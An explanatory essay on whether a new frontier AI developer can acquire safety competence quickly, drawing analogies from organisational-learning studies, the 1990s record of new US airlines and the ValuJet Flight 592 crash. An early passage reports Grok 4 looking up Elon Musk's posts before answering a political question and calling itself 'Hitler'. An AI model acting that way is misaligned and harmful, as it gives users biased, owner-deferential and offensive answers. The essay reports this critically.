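# Can a new frontier AI developer acquire safety competence quickly, or must it build up through experience?

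## What safety competence consists of and the ways to get it

A frontier AI developer trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best-known examples, but the group is growing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks. In *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), it counted six developers with a model above 50 in mid-July 2026, up from two in early June.

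Newcomers can reach this level quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, according to Contrary Research. Two years later its model Grok 4 scored 73 on the index as it then stood, three points ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google, according to the results reprinted in OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4*. Other parts of the launch went badly. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported that users found the model looked up Musk's posts before answering a question on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and gave its surname as "Hitler".

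A two-year-old company can train a frontier model, but whether it can also know how to do so safely is a separate question. New entrants in aviation, nuclear power and vaccine manufacturing faced versions of this question long before AI developers did. A new entrant here means an organisation in its first years of a hazardous activity, even if its parent company is old or its staff are experienced.

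### The parts of safety competence

Safety competence is an organisation's ability to find hazards in its own work, control them, and stop the work when it cannot. Part of it is individual skill, such as knowing how to draw out a model's hidden dangerous abilities or tell a harmless anomaly from a warning. Another part is written down in safety frameworks, which set out in advance how AI developers will test models for severe risks and act on the results. Developers also publish a system card with each model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

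Shared routines are harder to see. People who have worked together know whom to call when a test result looks wrong and whose alarm to take seriously. Organisation researchers use the term "transactive memory system" for this knowledge of who knows what. Argote and Ren (2012) explain that it takes time to develop because colleagues learn each other's strengths and weaknesses by watching one another perform tasks. Team training and experience of working together consistently predict how well it develops.

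An organisation needs to know its own system as well as the field. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a site licence holder to understand its own plant and the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) uses the term "core safety capability" for the knowledge, experience and resources that the licensee must keep in-house. General expertise in reactors would not be enough. By the same reasoning, an expert on language models does not yet know what a particular model learned in its training run.

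Finally, somebody must have the authority to stop a launch. Engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol had documented erosion of the space shuttle's booster seals for years. On the night before Challenger broke apart in 1986, they argued against launching because cold could make the seals fail. They had the skill but not the authority to halt the launch, and managers overruled them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so that those urging caution had to show that a launch was unsafe.

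### Five ways to get it

An organisation that lacks safety competence can hire individuals, take over an intact team that already works together, adopt someone else's procedures, or contract the work out. It can also build up experience by running the activity itself and learning from what goes wrong. Building up experience is inherently slow, so a newcomer in a hurry needs to know how far the other four can replace it.

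New AI developers usually start by hiring experienced people. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) lists Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI executives Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, and notes that Anthropic began the same way. Fortune (2026) calls the new generation "neolabs". Such founders bring their skills with them at once, but they leave behind the interactions among people, tasks and tools at their old employer. Argote and Ingram's *Knowledge transfer* (2000) argues that knowledge held in these interactions is the hardest to transfer because it is the least likely to fit a new setting. A team that moves together keeps the ties between its members, though it may still lose the tools and tasks around which those ties formed. Argote and Fahrenkopf's *Knowledge transfer in organizations* (2016) reviews the next fifteen years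 of research, and studies of people who changed employers test the idea directly.

A new developer can easily import procedures, since anyone can copy a published safety framework. Copying does not transfer tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and which passes mainly through working together. The sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge in the early 1970s among laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, and published the results as *The TEA Set* (1974). Collins recalled in an interview with Physics Today that everyone who worked only from written articles failed, building lasers that looked right but did not fire. The circuit diagram did not show that the lead from a large capacitor had to be very short, so builders put the heavy capacitor on the bench, too far from the electrode. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame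 that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

The atomic bomb is a larger example, which MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examine in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet Union still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original had taken (MacKenzie and Spinardi, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*). MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that producing plutonium in a war-damaged country took a massive effort, so a lack of tacit knowledge does not explain all four years. Britain may be the better comparison for an AI start-up with experienced founders, because several British scientists had worked on the original bomb. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project.

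Some tacit knowledge is quite easy to write down once somebody has noticed it. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, describes how Iranian engineers kept losing centrifuges, which went out of balance and disintegrated. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor at 60,000 revolutions a minute. The engineers probably lost weeks and a number of machines before they found the cause, but the remedy, fabric gloves, fits in one line of a manual. A newcomer could have learned that remedy from anyone who knew it, but could not have acquired a feel for the work so easily. Carrigan also found that states with successful weapons programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. They sent their own scientists to gain experience in foreign laboratories and then brought them back.

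Contracting out safety testing is already common in AI. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that it trained from scratch. The company's announcement, *Inkling* (2026), describes the model as not the strongest available. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports that the company ran its own evaluations and also used four outside organisations. Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

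Nuclear regulators say that a company buying outside expertise must be an "intelligent customer". As ONR defines it, the buyer has to understand when work is needed, specify it, set the standard, supervise it, and judge the result. It need not be able to do the detailed analysis itself, but it must know the limits of that analysis and challenge the contractor. A company building its first reactor may initially leave much of the design knowledge with the designer if it has a plan for moving that knowledge in-house during the project, but the designer never counts as part of the company's own core capability. ONR lists events to which poor decisions about contractors contributed directly, including the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010 and problems in building the Flamanville and Olkiluoto reactors. A new AI developer can therefore get test results from outside, but its own staff must know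 which tests to order and recognize when a reassuring result is wrong.

### Assets that a firm can buy and stocks that it must build

The most useful general account of why some parts of safety competence can be bought and others cannot comes from business strategy. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) argues that many of the resources a firm's strategy requires have no market. The paper was a response to the management scholar Jay Barney, who had analysed firms as buyers of such resources. A firm can hire labour, but it has to build its customers' trust or a reputation for quality by following consistent policies for years.

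Their image is a bathtub. The water level is the stock of know-how, the tap is current spending on research, and a leak stands for knowledge going out of date. A firm can open the tap in an instant, but the level takes time to rise. Several properties of the filling process decide how hard it is for a rival to catch up:

- Time compression diseconomies are the extra cost, or poorer result, of building the same capability in less time. Doubling research spending for half as long yields less know-how. Dierickx and Cool illustrate this with an English lord who tells an American visitor that a perfect lawn needs only good soil, seed, water and mowing, kept up for five centuries.
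- Asset erosion is the leak. Stocks decay without maintenance.
- Causal ambiguity means that even the owner may be unable to say what produced the stock. A developer with a good safety record may not know which of its habits earned it, and an imitator has to guess.

They add that a large stock can make it easier to add more, and that one stock may depend on another. For instance, a developer with few users sees few of the unusual failures that many users would expose.

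The theory is about profits, and it explicitly acknowledges that many kinds of accumulation lack these properties. Barney's reply, *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, argued that stocks extend the market model without limiting it, because the cost of building a stock can be compared with its value. Applying the theory to safety is an analogy, but it has some support. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating a safety culture as a component that an organisation can install with predictable effect. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) found that fewer than 40 per cent of 24 countries had fairly stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety auditing. It linked the uneven progress to a dependence on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment.

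### What haste costs, in an invented example

A small model makes the mechanism concrete. It is an illustration, with no data behind it. Let S be the stock of safety competence, d the share that erodes each year, and x the year's spending:

S(next year) = (1 − d) × S(this year) + √x

The square root represents time compression diseconomies, meaning that four times the spending in a year brings only twice the gain. Without erosion, a new entrant that starts from zero and wants four units can gain one unit a year at a cost of 1 each, for a total of 4 over four years. Gaining all four in one year would cost 16. Erosion changes this comparison, as shown by the total costs below, which assume equal spending every year.

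| Time taken | No erosion | A quarter erodes yearly | Half erodes yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Two years | 8 | 10.4 | 14.2 |
| Four years | 4 | 8.6 | 18.2 |

If half the stock of competence goes out of date each year, building it steadily over four years costs more than the crash programme, because most of the early work is obsolete by the end. This matters for AI, where models and methods change within months. Dierickx and Cool likewise argued that the faster a firm's stock decays, the less advantage it gets from already holding a large one. A newcomer is therefore at the greatest disadvantage in kinds of competence that last, such as the habit of investigating anomalies, and at less of a disadvantage in expertise in last year's test methods.

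Besides money, a developer is limited by how quickly it can absorb new staff. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) includes limits on absorption among the causes of the extra costs of moving quickly. If a developer grows from 100 people to 300 in a year, at most a third of the staff then have a year's tenure, and fewer if anyone has left. Shared routines thin out even faster. Of the 44,850 possible pairs among 300 people, only the 4,950 pairs within the original hundred (about 11 per cent) can have worked together at the company for a year. Even if the newcomers are all excellent and some know each other from elsewhere, most of them still have to find out who knows what.

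### Why competence is hard to measure

None of these quantities is easy to observe. Severe accidents are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. If one developer has a 1 per cent chance of a severe accident each year and another has a 5 per cent chance, their chances of getting through ten years without one are about 90 and 60 per cent respectively. Ten years without an accident would therefore do little to distinguish them, and no frontier laboratory is much more than a decade old, as Barkett and colleagues note.

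Waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn. Older industries improved step by step after disasters, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to try again. Small failures are a better source of lessons if the organisation notices them. *Unsafe at any AUC* says that many of the weak signals of failure appear in maintenance, which organisations focused on new features tend to neglect.

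Outsiders mostly have a developer's documents, which are much easier to observe than its skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld bad results. It recommends that independent auditors see governance records and interview staff. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest, and the top two are not yet feasible. A well-written safety framework is therefore weak evidence of competence, particularly when the developer could have copied it.

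When a company omits a safety test, outsiders can't tell from the omission alone whether it was unable to run the test or chose to ship without it. The two problems need different remedies. Pressure from customers or regulators may change an unwilling company's behavior within weeks, but a company that lacks the ability will keep failing after it starts trying. A quick response to pressure therefore suggests that the company already had the ability, but this evidence is imperfect because a company can write a safety document faster than it can learn to run the test.

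Sincere and capable people can also come to accept a growing risk because nothing has gone wrong so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and Barkett and colleagues contrast it with the "amoral calculator", who knowingly trades safety for gain. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when it approved the flight-control software behind two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Years of operation therefore do not guarantee competence, and an old company is not automatically the right standard for a new one.

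A newcomer's history counts as evidence only if the record shows what the organisation bought, what it did not or could not buy, how long it took to develop the rest, and how its operations turned out. Operating results need the most careful interpretation, because an accident is weak evidence about ability if the organisation never tried to prevent it, and a year or two without accidents is weak evidence of anything.

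## Studies of moving skilled people and of hurried learning

Researchers can test whether competence moves with people, and whether organisations can acquire it faster, in industries that keep good records. They have studied surgeons, financial analysts, fertility clinics, oil companies, drug makers, airlines and satellite launchers. None of these is an AI developer, so the results carry over only by analogy, but they provide measurements for a theory that otherwise rests on comparisons with bathtubs and lawns.

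### Skilled people in a new workplace

Many heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital within a short period, which lets researchers compare the same person's performance in different places. Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, used patient deaths to measure how well such surgeons did at each hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not with the number done at other hospitals. If practice built only personal skill, operations at any hospital should have helped equally.

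Huckman and Pisano offer preliminary evidence that the difference comes from familiarity with the hospital's own assets, which could include colleagues and routines as well as equipment. Cause and effect could partly run the other way, since a hospital has reason to send more patients to a surgeon whose patients do well there. The result also concerns only the gain from recent practice. The years of training that make someone a heart surgeon presumably carry over well enough to a new hospital, so hiring one still makes sense for a hospital that wants to offer heart surgery.

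Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found in *Can They Take It With Them?* that star security analysts, who study companies and advise investors on their shares, got worse as soon as they changed employers and stayed worse for at least five years. This happened even though analysts would seem to depend on their employers much less than surgeons do. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda (2004) describes the sample as research analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996. The size of the decline depended on where the analysts went and with whom.

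| Kind of move | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| Alone, or to a firm with lesser capabilities | Largest declines |
| To a firm with equivalent capabilities | Decline for two years |
| To a firm with better capabilities | No significant decline |
| With other team members | No significant decline |

An analyst could therefore avoid the loss by bringing colleagues or by joining a firm whose resources made up for what the analyst had left behind. A new AI developer can usually offer only the chance to bring colleagues. A researcher who leaves a leading laboratory for a start-up is moving to a firm with lesser capabilities, at least in tools, data and support staff, and that was the worst kind of move in the study unless colleagues came too.

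Some decline would be likely even without a move, because people become stars partly through luck, which tends not to last. But this should affect those who move with colleagues as much as those who move alone, so it does not easily explain the gap between them. Selection might explain it. A bank that hires a whole team has probably committed money and attention to that line of business, and colleagues may follow only a star whose prospects look good. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a team of analysts can keep covering the same companies from a new office, whereas a safety team that changes employers has to get to know a different model.

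### Learning in a hurry

In *The origins of time compression diseconomies*, Srikanth, Anand and Stan (2021) used data from British IVF clinics to test the theory that organisations learn less from experience when they hurry. They tracked how each clinic's treatment success rate changed as it gained experience. Clinics that accumulated experience faster improved less for the same amount of it. For example, if two clinics had each treated a thousand patients, one in two years and the other in five, these results suggest that the slower clinic would typically have improved more.

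The penalty was heavier at clinics that mainly treated complex cases and lighter at clinics that employed an integrator, someone who coordinates the specialists involved in a treatment. Srikanth and colleagues propose that the penalty arises because specialists learn at different rates. In a fast-growing clinic, one group could be using a method that another has not yet learned, and somebody has to notice the mismatch. An AI developer has similar divisions between the people who train a model, those who test it and those who run it for the public.

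The clinic data are observational, however. A clinic that expands quickly may attract different patients or have managers who care less about quality, and either could hold down its success rate even if speed did not affect learning.

Organisations can also grow and improve at the same time. *Getting Down to Business* found that after corporate chains bought American fertility clinics, treatment cycles rose by 27.2 per cent and success rates by 13.6 per cent, compared with the trend at other clinics. One plausible explanation is that an experienced owner can supply what a growing clinic has no time to learn for itself. But chains may pick clinics that are ready to improve.

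Evidence from the oil and gas industry is harder to reconcile with the theory. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) estimated how completion time affected the cost of 459 investment projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. About 88 per cent of the projects would have been cheaper if finished sooner. On average, a firm could have saved $6.3 million on a project by finishing it a month sooner. Only 12 per cent showed the extra costs of haste that the theory predicts.

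Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida conclude that such costs exist but are less common than the literature assumes. A firm has to trade speed against cost only once it has used up its slack, and most of these firms had plenty left. An organisation learns nothing from months spent waiting for a late delivery. By the same logic, a developer that takes twice as long as a rival over its safety testing has not necessarily learned more. However, the study measured cost, and a project finished early and cheaply can still be dangerous. Firms with more management experience also tended to be better at saving time efficiently, which suggests that a newcomer would be at a disadvantage.

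Desai and Madsen (2022), in *Take Your Time?*, partly reconcile the two views using the full record of orbital satellite launches from 1957 to 2017. Organisations generally learned more when they launched again quickly, but a slower pace worked better when the launch was novel or complex, or when it followed a recent failure. A company's first frontier model is both novel and complex, so it is among the activities that haste harms most.

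### When laboratory work can replace experience

A newcomer might save time by learning in the laboratory what others learned in operation. Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, called this "learning-before-doing" and asked when it works. The paper compared 23 projects to develop manufacturing processes for drugs, some of them conventional chemicals and others biotechnology products made with living cells. The chemical projects that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished sooner, but extra laboratory work did not seem to save time in the biotechnology projects.

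Pisano's explanation is that chemists knew the theory and practice of their processes well enough to learn a good deal about a full-size plant from a small experiment. Biotechnology production was still closer to an art, and success in a flask was a poor guide to results in the factory. More flask experiments could not solve this, because the companies lacked the theory connecting flask results to factory results.

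The study covered only 23 projects in two groups, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit of laboratory work in biotechnology. It also measured development time, which is not a direct measure of safety. Pisano returned to the subject in *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology* (1996).

The distinction matters in fields whose theory is young, such as AI safety. Testing a model for safety before release is a form of learning before doing. It is most useful when theory explains how the model's behaviour in tests relates to its behaviour in use, which developers only partly understand. A newcomer therefore can't make up for missing experience just by running more tests of the same kind. It can make the tests more like real use, for instance by first releasing a model to a small group of users and watching what goes wrong, but that takes longer and exposes those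 users to the failures the company hopes to learn from.

Thin theory is a problem for established developers too, because they struggle to tell which of their lessons will apply to the next model. Some of their experience may therefore be worth less than it seems. If the theory improves, later entrants will be able to learn in the laboratory some of what the first developers had to learn from their users.

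### Learning from accidents

A newcomer would much rather learn from other organisations' accidents than from its own. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied how airlines learn from both. They examined 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997, and measured how many each airline had per 100,000 departures.

Older airlines had fewer events per departure. In the basic model, each additional year of age was associated with about 0.2 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. Raw rates differed greatly by size, from 1.18 at the largest carriers to 8.78 at medium-sized regional ones, but size made no significant difference once the model allowed for age and other factors. Survival may explain part of the age effect, since a dangerous young airline is more likely to go out of business. Some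 of it is probably real improvement, because the effect also appeared when Haunschild and Sullivan compared airlines with their own past, although that comparison makes it hard to separate an airline's age from the general passage of time.

How much airlines learned from their accidents depended on how varied the causes were. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety with an index:

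H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes that fall into category i. An accident with one mechanical error, one pilot error and one maintenance error scores 1.10, while one with two mechanical errors and a pilot error scores 0.64. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across an airline's recent events was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures. Repeated errors of one type did not make that type less common, except in accidents with a single cause.

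An airline executive gave the researchers an example of why variety might help. One of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the plane. Within a year of that accident, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines, which lost their oil in flight. The two accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked for something they shared and found that both the pilot and the crew had been in a hurry, in a culture that put on-time departures first. After either accident alone, the airline could more easily have blamed one person and stopped there.

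Specialist airlines, which flew few types of aircraft, learned the most from their own varied accidents. Airlines with mixed fleets improved instead as the whole industry gained experience. They seem to have learned from others, although the measure of industry experience also reflects better technology and new regulations. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that airlines with mixed fleets are more likely to have departments that analyse industry data, and that regulators may press them harder. An AI start-up with a single product looks more like a specialist. It can read every published report of incidents elsewhere, but it probably also needs people whose job is to turn those reports into changes.

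Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), a study of satellite launches, found that organisations learned more from their failures than from their successes and forgot those lessons more slowly. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. It also reports that after a year, organisations still had 89 per cent of the knowledge they had gained from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had gained from successes. If those rates stayed constant, about 70 per cent of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, and about 4 per cent of the knowledge from a success.

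Airlines may forget faster. In Haunschild and Sullivan's best-fitting model, an event from three years earlier had a third of the weight of one from the previous year, and older events had none. Other weightings led to similar conclusions, so this is weak evidence about how fast airlines forget.

An organisation also has to recognise a failure before it can learn from it. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost insulating foam during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated very little. After another loss of foam led to the destruction of Columbia and the deaths of its seven crew members in 2003, a commission recommended 29 changes. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai attributes the weaker response in 2002 to the Atlantis flight being counted as a success. Desai advises organisations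 to study small failures and near misses, although the research found that organisations learn poorly from them.

The claim that organisations learn more from failure than from success has a statistical problem. The usual method predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied this method to simulated data in which every attempt had the same 1 per cent chance of failing, so there was nothing to learn. The method still regularly found significant learning from failure. Between one failure and the next, the total of past failures stays the same while the total of successes rises. Because each such run ends in a failure, failures seem to follow a build-up of successes, and success appears to make failure more likely.

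A safer method is to look only at the most recent attempts. Using it on about 112,000 US liver transplants produced no direct evidence that hospitals learned from deaths. If anything, a patient's death within a day of surgery was associated with a slightly higher risk for the next patient.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the airline and launch studies among those that used similar methods, but does not claim to refute either. The launch study is more exposed to the known bias because it used both running totals. The airline study counted only the previous three years, and its main finding concerns the variety of causes, with the number of accidents held constant. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* examined individual heart surgeons and found nearly the opposite of the launch study. Surgeons did better after more successes of their own and worse after more failures.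 The bias pushes in the other direction, so it cannot explain that result. Organisations may learn differently than individuals do, because they can ask people who were not responsible for a failure to investigate it.

### What a newcomer should expect

A start-up might hire safety researchers one at a time from better-equipped laboratories, triple its staff in a year and rely on laboratory tests before each release. If its recruits resemble the analysts, they will work below their former level for several years, and by the time they recover, much of what they knew on arrival could be out of date. The people who train, test and run the models will learn at different speeds, and the tests will miss some problems that appear only in use.

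A start-up that recruits colleagues who already work together, employs someone to coordinate the specialists and investigates its small failures should do better than one that grows just as fast without doing these things. The studies cannot show how much better, because each measured only one or two of these factors in a single trade. Findings also differ on how long catching up takes. Analysts who moved between equal firms recovered after two years, while the airline results suggest that improvement can continue for much longer.

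Most of this research measured ordinary performance, such as the quality of analysts' work, the success of fertility treatment or the cost of a project. Even the studies closest to safety depend on events common enough to count. Roughly 9 per cent of the satellite launches failed. Fatal airline accidents occurred on only about one in three million flights, so Haunschild and Sullivan combined them with non-fatal ones, reasoning that the same factors seem to affect both. If minor and severe AI failures also share causes, a newcomer that reduces its everyday failures also makes a disaster less likely. Otherwise, a company could get steadily better at handling the failures it sees every week and remain unprepared for a kind it has never seen.

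## Airlines: new US carriers in the 1990s and the rebuilding of Korean Air

An airline can buy or hire almost everything it needs to start flying. It can hire experienced pilots, contract repair companies to maintain its fleet, and use the manuals that manufacturers supply with their aircraft. After the United States deregulated air travel in 1978, dozens of new airlines started this way, and federal agencies recorded what went wrong at each one.

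### The record of 79 new airlines

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal programmes for Congress, used these records to compare new airlines with old ones. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) covered 79 airlines that were in their first five years of scheduled service at some point between 1990 and 1994. Of these, 29 were large airlines, which mostly flew jets, and 50 were commuter airlines, which generally flew smaller aircraft.

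GAO counted three kinds of event. An accident kills or seriously injures someone, or substantially damages the aircraft. An incident is a lesser event that affects safety, such as an engine malfunction. An enforcement action is a response by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to an apparent violation, and ranges from a warning notice to the loss of the airline's certificate. The rates below are per 100,000 departures.

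| | New, large | Established, large | New, commuter | Established, commuter | All new | All established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14.8 | 7.3 |

The overall accident rates, 0.60 for the newcomers and 0.36 for the established airlines, overstate the difference. Among established airlines, commuters had more accidents per departure than large carriers, and commuters made 86 per cent of the newcomers' flights but only a third of the established airlines' flights. If the newcomers' commuters and large carriers had each had the same accident rate as their established counterparts, the newcomers would have had about 9.5 accidents. They had 13, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 16 per cent of the time.

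Nearly all of the excess came from the large airlines. GAO's appendix lists four accidents in 295,637 departures by new large carriers, where the established rate predicts 0.9. If accidents happen independently of one another, the chance of four or more is:

P(4 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.9) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9²/2 + 0.9³/6) ≈ 0.013

A gap this big would therefore arise by luck only about once in 75 comparisons. That suggests a real difference, but four accidents are weak evidence. They happened at three airlines, so two were at the same company and may have shared a cause. Counting those two as one event raises that probability to about 6 per cent. Three of the four also happened in the fourth or fifth year of operation, when these airlines made only 14 per cent of their flights. If the trouble were simply a lack of practice, one would expect more of the accidents to have happened earlier.

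Incidents are much more informative because there were many more of them. The newcomers had 176, compared with about 123 expected at the established carriers' rates for the same mix of flights. The next table shows this comparison for each year of operation.

| Year of operation | Departures | Incidents | Incidents expected at established rates | Enforcement actions per 100,000 departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
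| First | 223,661 | 12 | 13 | 16.1 |
| Second | 444,170 | 42 | 25 | 26.1 |
| Third | 536,483 | 58 | 30 | 16.2 |
| Fourth | 392,231 | 33 | 23 | 12.0 |
| Fifth | 565,094 | 31 | 33 | 6.0 |

In their first year, the new airlines did no worse than established ones. Incidents peaked in the second and third years, at up to twice the expected number, and returned to normal by the fifth. Among the large carriers alone, the rate was highest in the fourth year, but that figure is based on five incidents. This pattern differs from an ordinary learning curve, which would start at its worst point and improve from there. Reading the age effect that Haunschild and Sullivan found as a straight line would also miss the early rise.

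The return to normal by the fifth year may make the new airlines look better than they were. The airlines in their fifth year were mostly different companies from those in their first, and the group excluded any that had already closed. Under-reporting, which GAO acknowledged as a weakness of the incident data, could also explain part of the low first-year figure.

Enforcement actions are a poorer measure of safety because they depend on how often the regulator inspects. The FAA inspected new large airlines once every 20 departures and established ones once every 66, so it would have found more violations at the new ones even if both groups had been equally careful. But the new large airlines also received about two and a half times as many actions per inspection, so more frequent inspections probably explain only part of the eightfold gap.

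The newcomers also varied more than the averages suggest. Ten of the 29 large ones accounted for 74 per cent of the enforcement actions against their group, and eight had none. The Transportation Department objected to judging newcomers by so few events, pointing out that 41 of the 79 had no incident or accident and another 17 had only one incident, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Says Lapses In Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate "Long-standing Problems"* (1997). This is a fair warning against condemning new airlines as a class, but it is weaker evidence that the 41 were safe, because many of them flew very little. An airline that made 10,000 departures at the established incident rate would have a 59 per cent chance of having no incidents.

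GAO did not establish why incidents rose after the first year. FAA officials, who had never analysed the question, suggested that fleets had expanded faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain the aircraft. By then they had an obvious example, which had become the best-documented case of a new airline outgrowing its controls.

### ValuJet's growth

ValuJet began flying from Atlanta in October 1993 with two second-hand DC-9 jets and eight flights a day. By December 1994 it had 22 aircraft and 124 daily flights, and by May 1996 it had 52 aircraft. These figures come from *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates accidents.

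ValuJet did hire an experienced senior vice-president of operations, who arrived in June 1994 expecting a smoothly running company. The executive instead found poor maintenance records and "lots of sloppiness due to rapid growth", and described the director of quality assurance in the maintenance department as "way over his head". Early in 1995 the executive told the company's president that the growth was straining the system, and the two agreed to add no more than 18 to 21 aircraft a year. ValuJet still increased its number of DC-9s by 26 that year, to 48, exceeding the agreed limit.

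Contractors made this pace possible. ValuJet could do routine checks itself but lacked the equipment and authorisation for heavy maintenance. It used 21 outside companies to work on its aircraft. One of the three that did heavy maintenance was SabreTech in Miami, a repair station that had held a federal certificate since 1969 but whose owner had bought it only in 1995.

SabreTech was itself short of permanent staff. Of the 587 people who logged hours on three ValuJet aircraft there in early 1996, 442 came from other labour suppliers, and only about a third of those held a mechanic's licence. ValuJet assigned three representatives to watch the work, but two of them were consultants, also from outside firms, and one of those two mostly handled schedules and paperwork. Under the contract, none of the three could supervise or control SabreTech's workers.

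### The crash of Flight 592

SabreTech's work included replacing chemical oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when they go off. Anyone removing an unspent generator has to cover its firing mechanism with a safety cap. SabreTech's mechanics had no caps, but signed paperwork indicating that they had fitted them. They put the wrong tags on the generators, and a stock clerk packed them without hazard labels and sent them to ValuJet as company cargo. On 11 May 1996 at least one went off in the hold of Flight 592. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades about ten minutes after take-off, and all 110 people on board died.

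ValuJet had supplied SabreTech with its maintenance manual, work cards and technical library. But SabreTech had no list of the hazardous materials it handled and relied on workers to recognise them from experience. It had no experience of handling oxygen generators. ValuJet trained its own staff to recognise hazardous materials but did not give that training to SabreTech.

Even inside ValuJet, people disagreed about whether the airline could carry hazardous materials. Two company manuals prohibited it, but a recent maintenance procedure gave instructions for shipping several hazardous aircraft parts. The dispatcher on duty that day believed the airline could carry them. Miami's ramp workers had learned to refuse such packages and had never received the maintenance procedure.

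A ValuJet audit of SabreTech had come close to finding the problem. It found that spray bottles were not properly labelled with their contents and that SabreTech lacked adequate records of parts scrapped at the end of their permitted life. Some of the defects remained at a follow-up visit in March 1996, and SabreTech had not responded in writing by the time of the crash. ValuJet had scheduled its next audit for no later than April 1998. An organisation used to overseeing contractors might have treated these small findings as a reason to look harder at how SabreTech handled discarded parts, though that is easier to see with hindsight.

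The NTSB concluded that ValuJet had outgrown its ability to coordinate and oversee its maintenance. It named the airline's poor oversight as one of three probable causes, along with SabreTech's handling of the generators and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. Generators had caused fires before, and the NTSB found that many other airlines' procedures for shipping hazardous parts did not fully comply with the rules. An older airline could have suffered a similar accident, but ValuJet's inexperience and growth removed several chances to prevent this one.

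### A regulator that was also outgrown

FAA oversight did not make up for ValuJet's weaknesses. FAA inspectors carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet before the crash, but the agency's principal maintenance inspector for the airline never completed one at SabreTech. The FAA's Atlanta office had asked for more staff to keep up with ValuJet. Headquarters refused, using a staffing model that ignored how fast an airline was growing. According to GAO, through the end of 1994 ValuJet had an incident rate 40 per cent above the average for new large airlines but received about a third as many inspections.

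The FAA had enough information to act earlier. In mid-February 1996 a headquarters team recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to requalify for its certificate, but neither the Atlanta office nor the airline saw that recommendation until after the crash. At the end of the month the Atlanta office wrote to ValuJet that the airline appeared to have no structure to handle its growth, and stopped it from expanding further. The NTSB approved of the action but thought it came too late. Freezing the fleet at 50-odd aircraft did nothing to improve the oversight of contractors already at work.

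ValuJet stopped flying in June 1996 under an agreement with the FAA. When it returned at the end of September, it had up to nine aircraft, one cabin and equipment configuration instead of eleven, and far fewer contractors. It had also retrained its maintenance staff and pilots and added managers. The FAA thus let the airline shrink to a size its managers could plausibly control, rather than expecting it to learn within three months how to run 51 aircraft safely.

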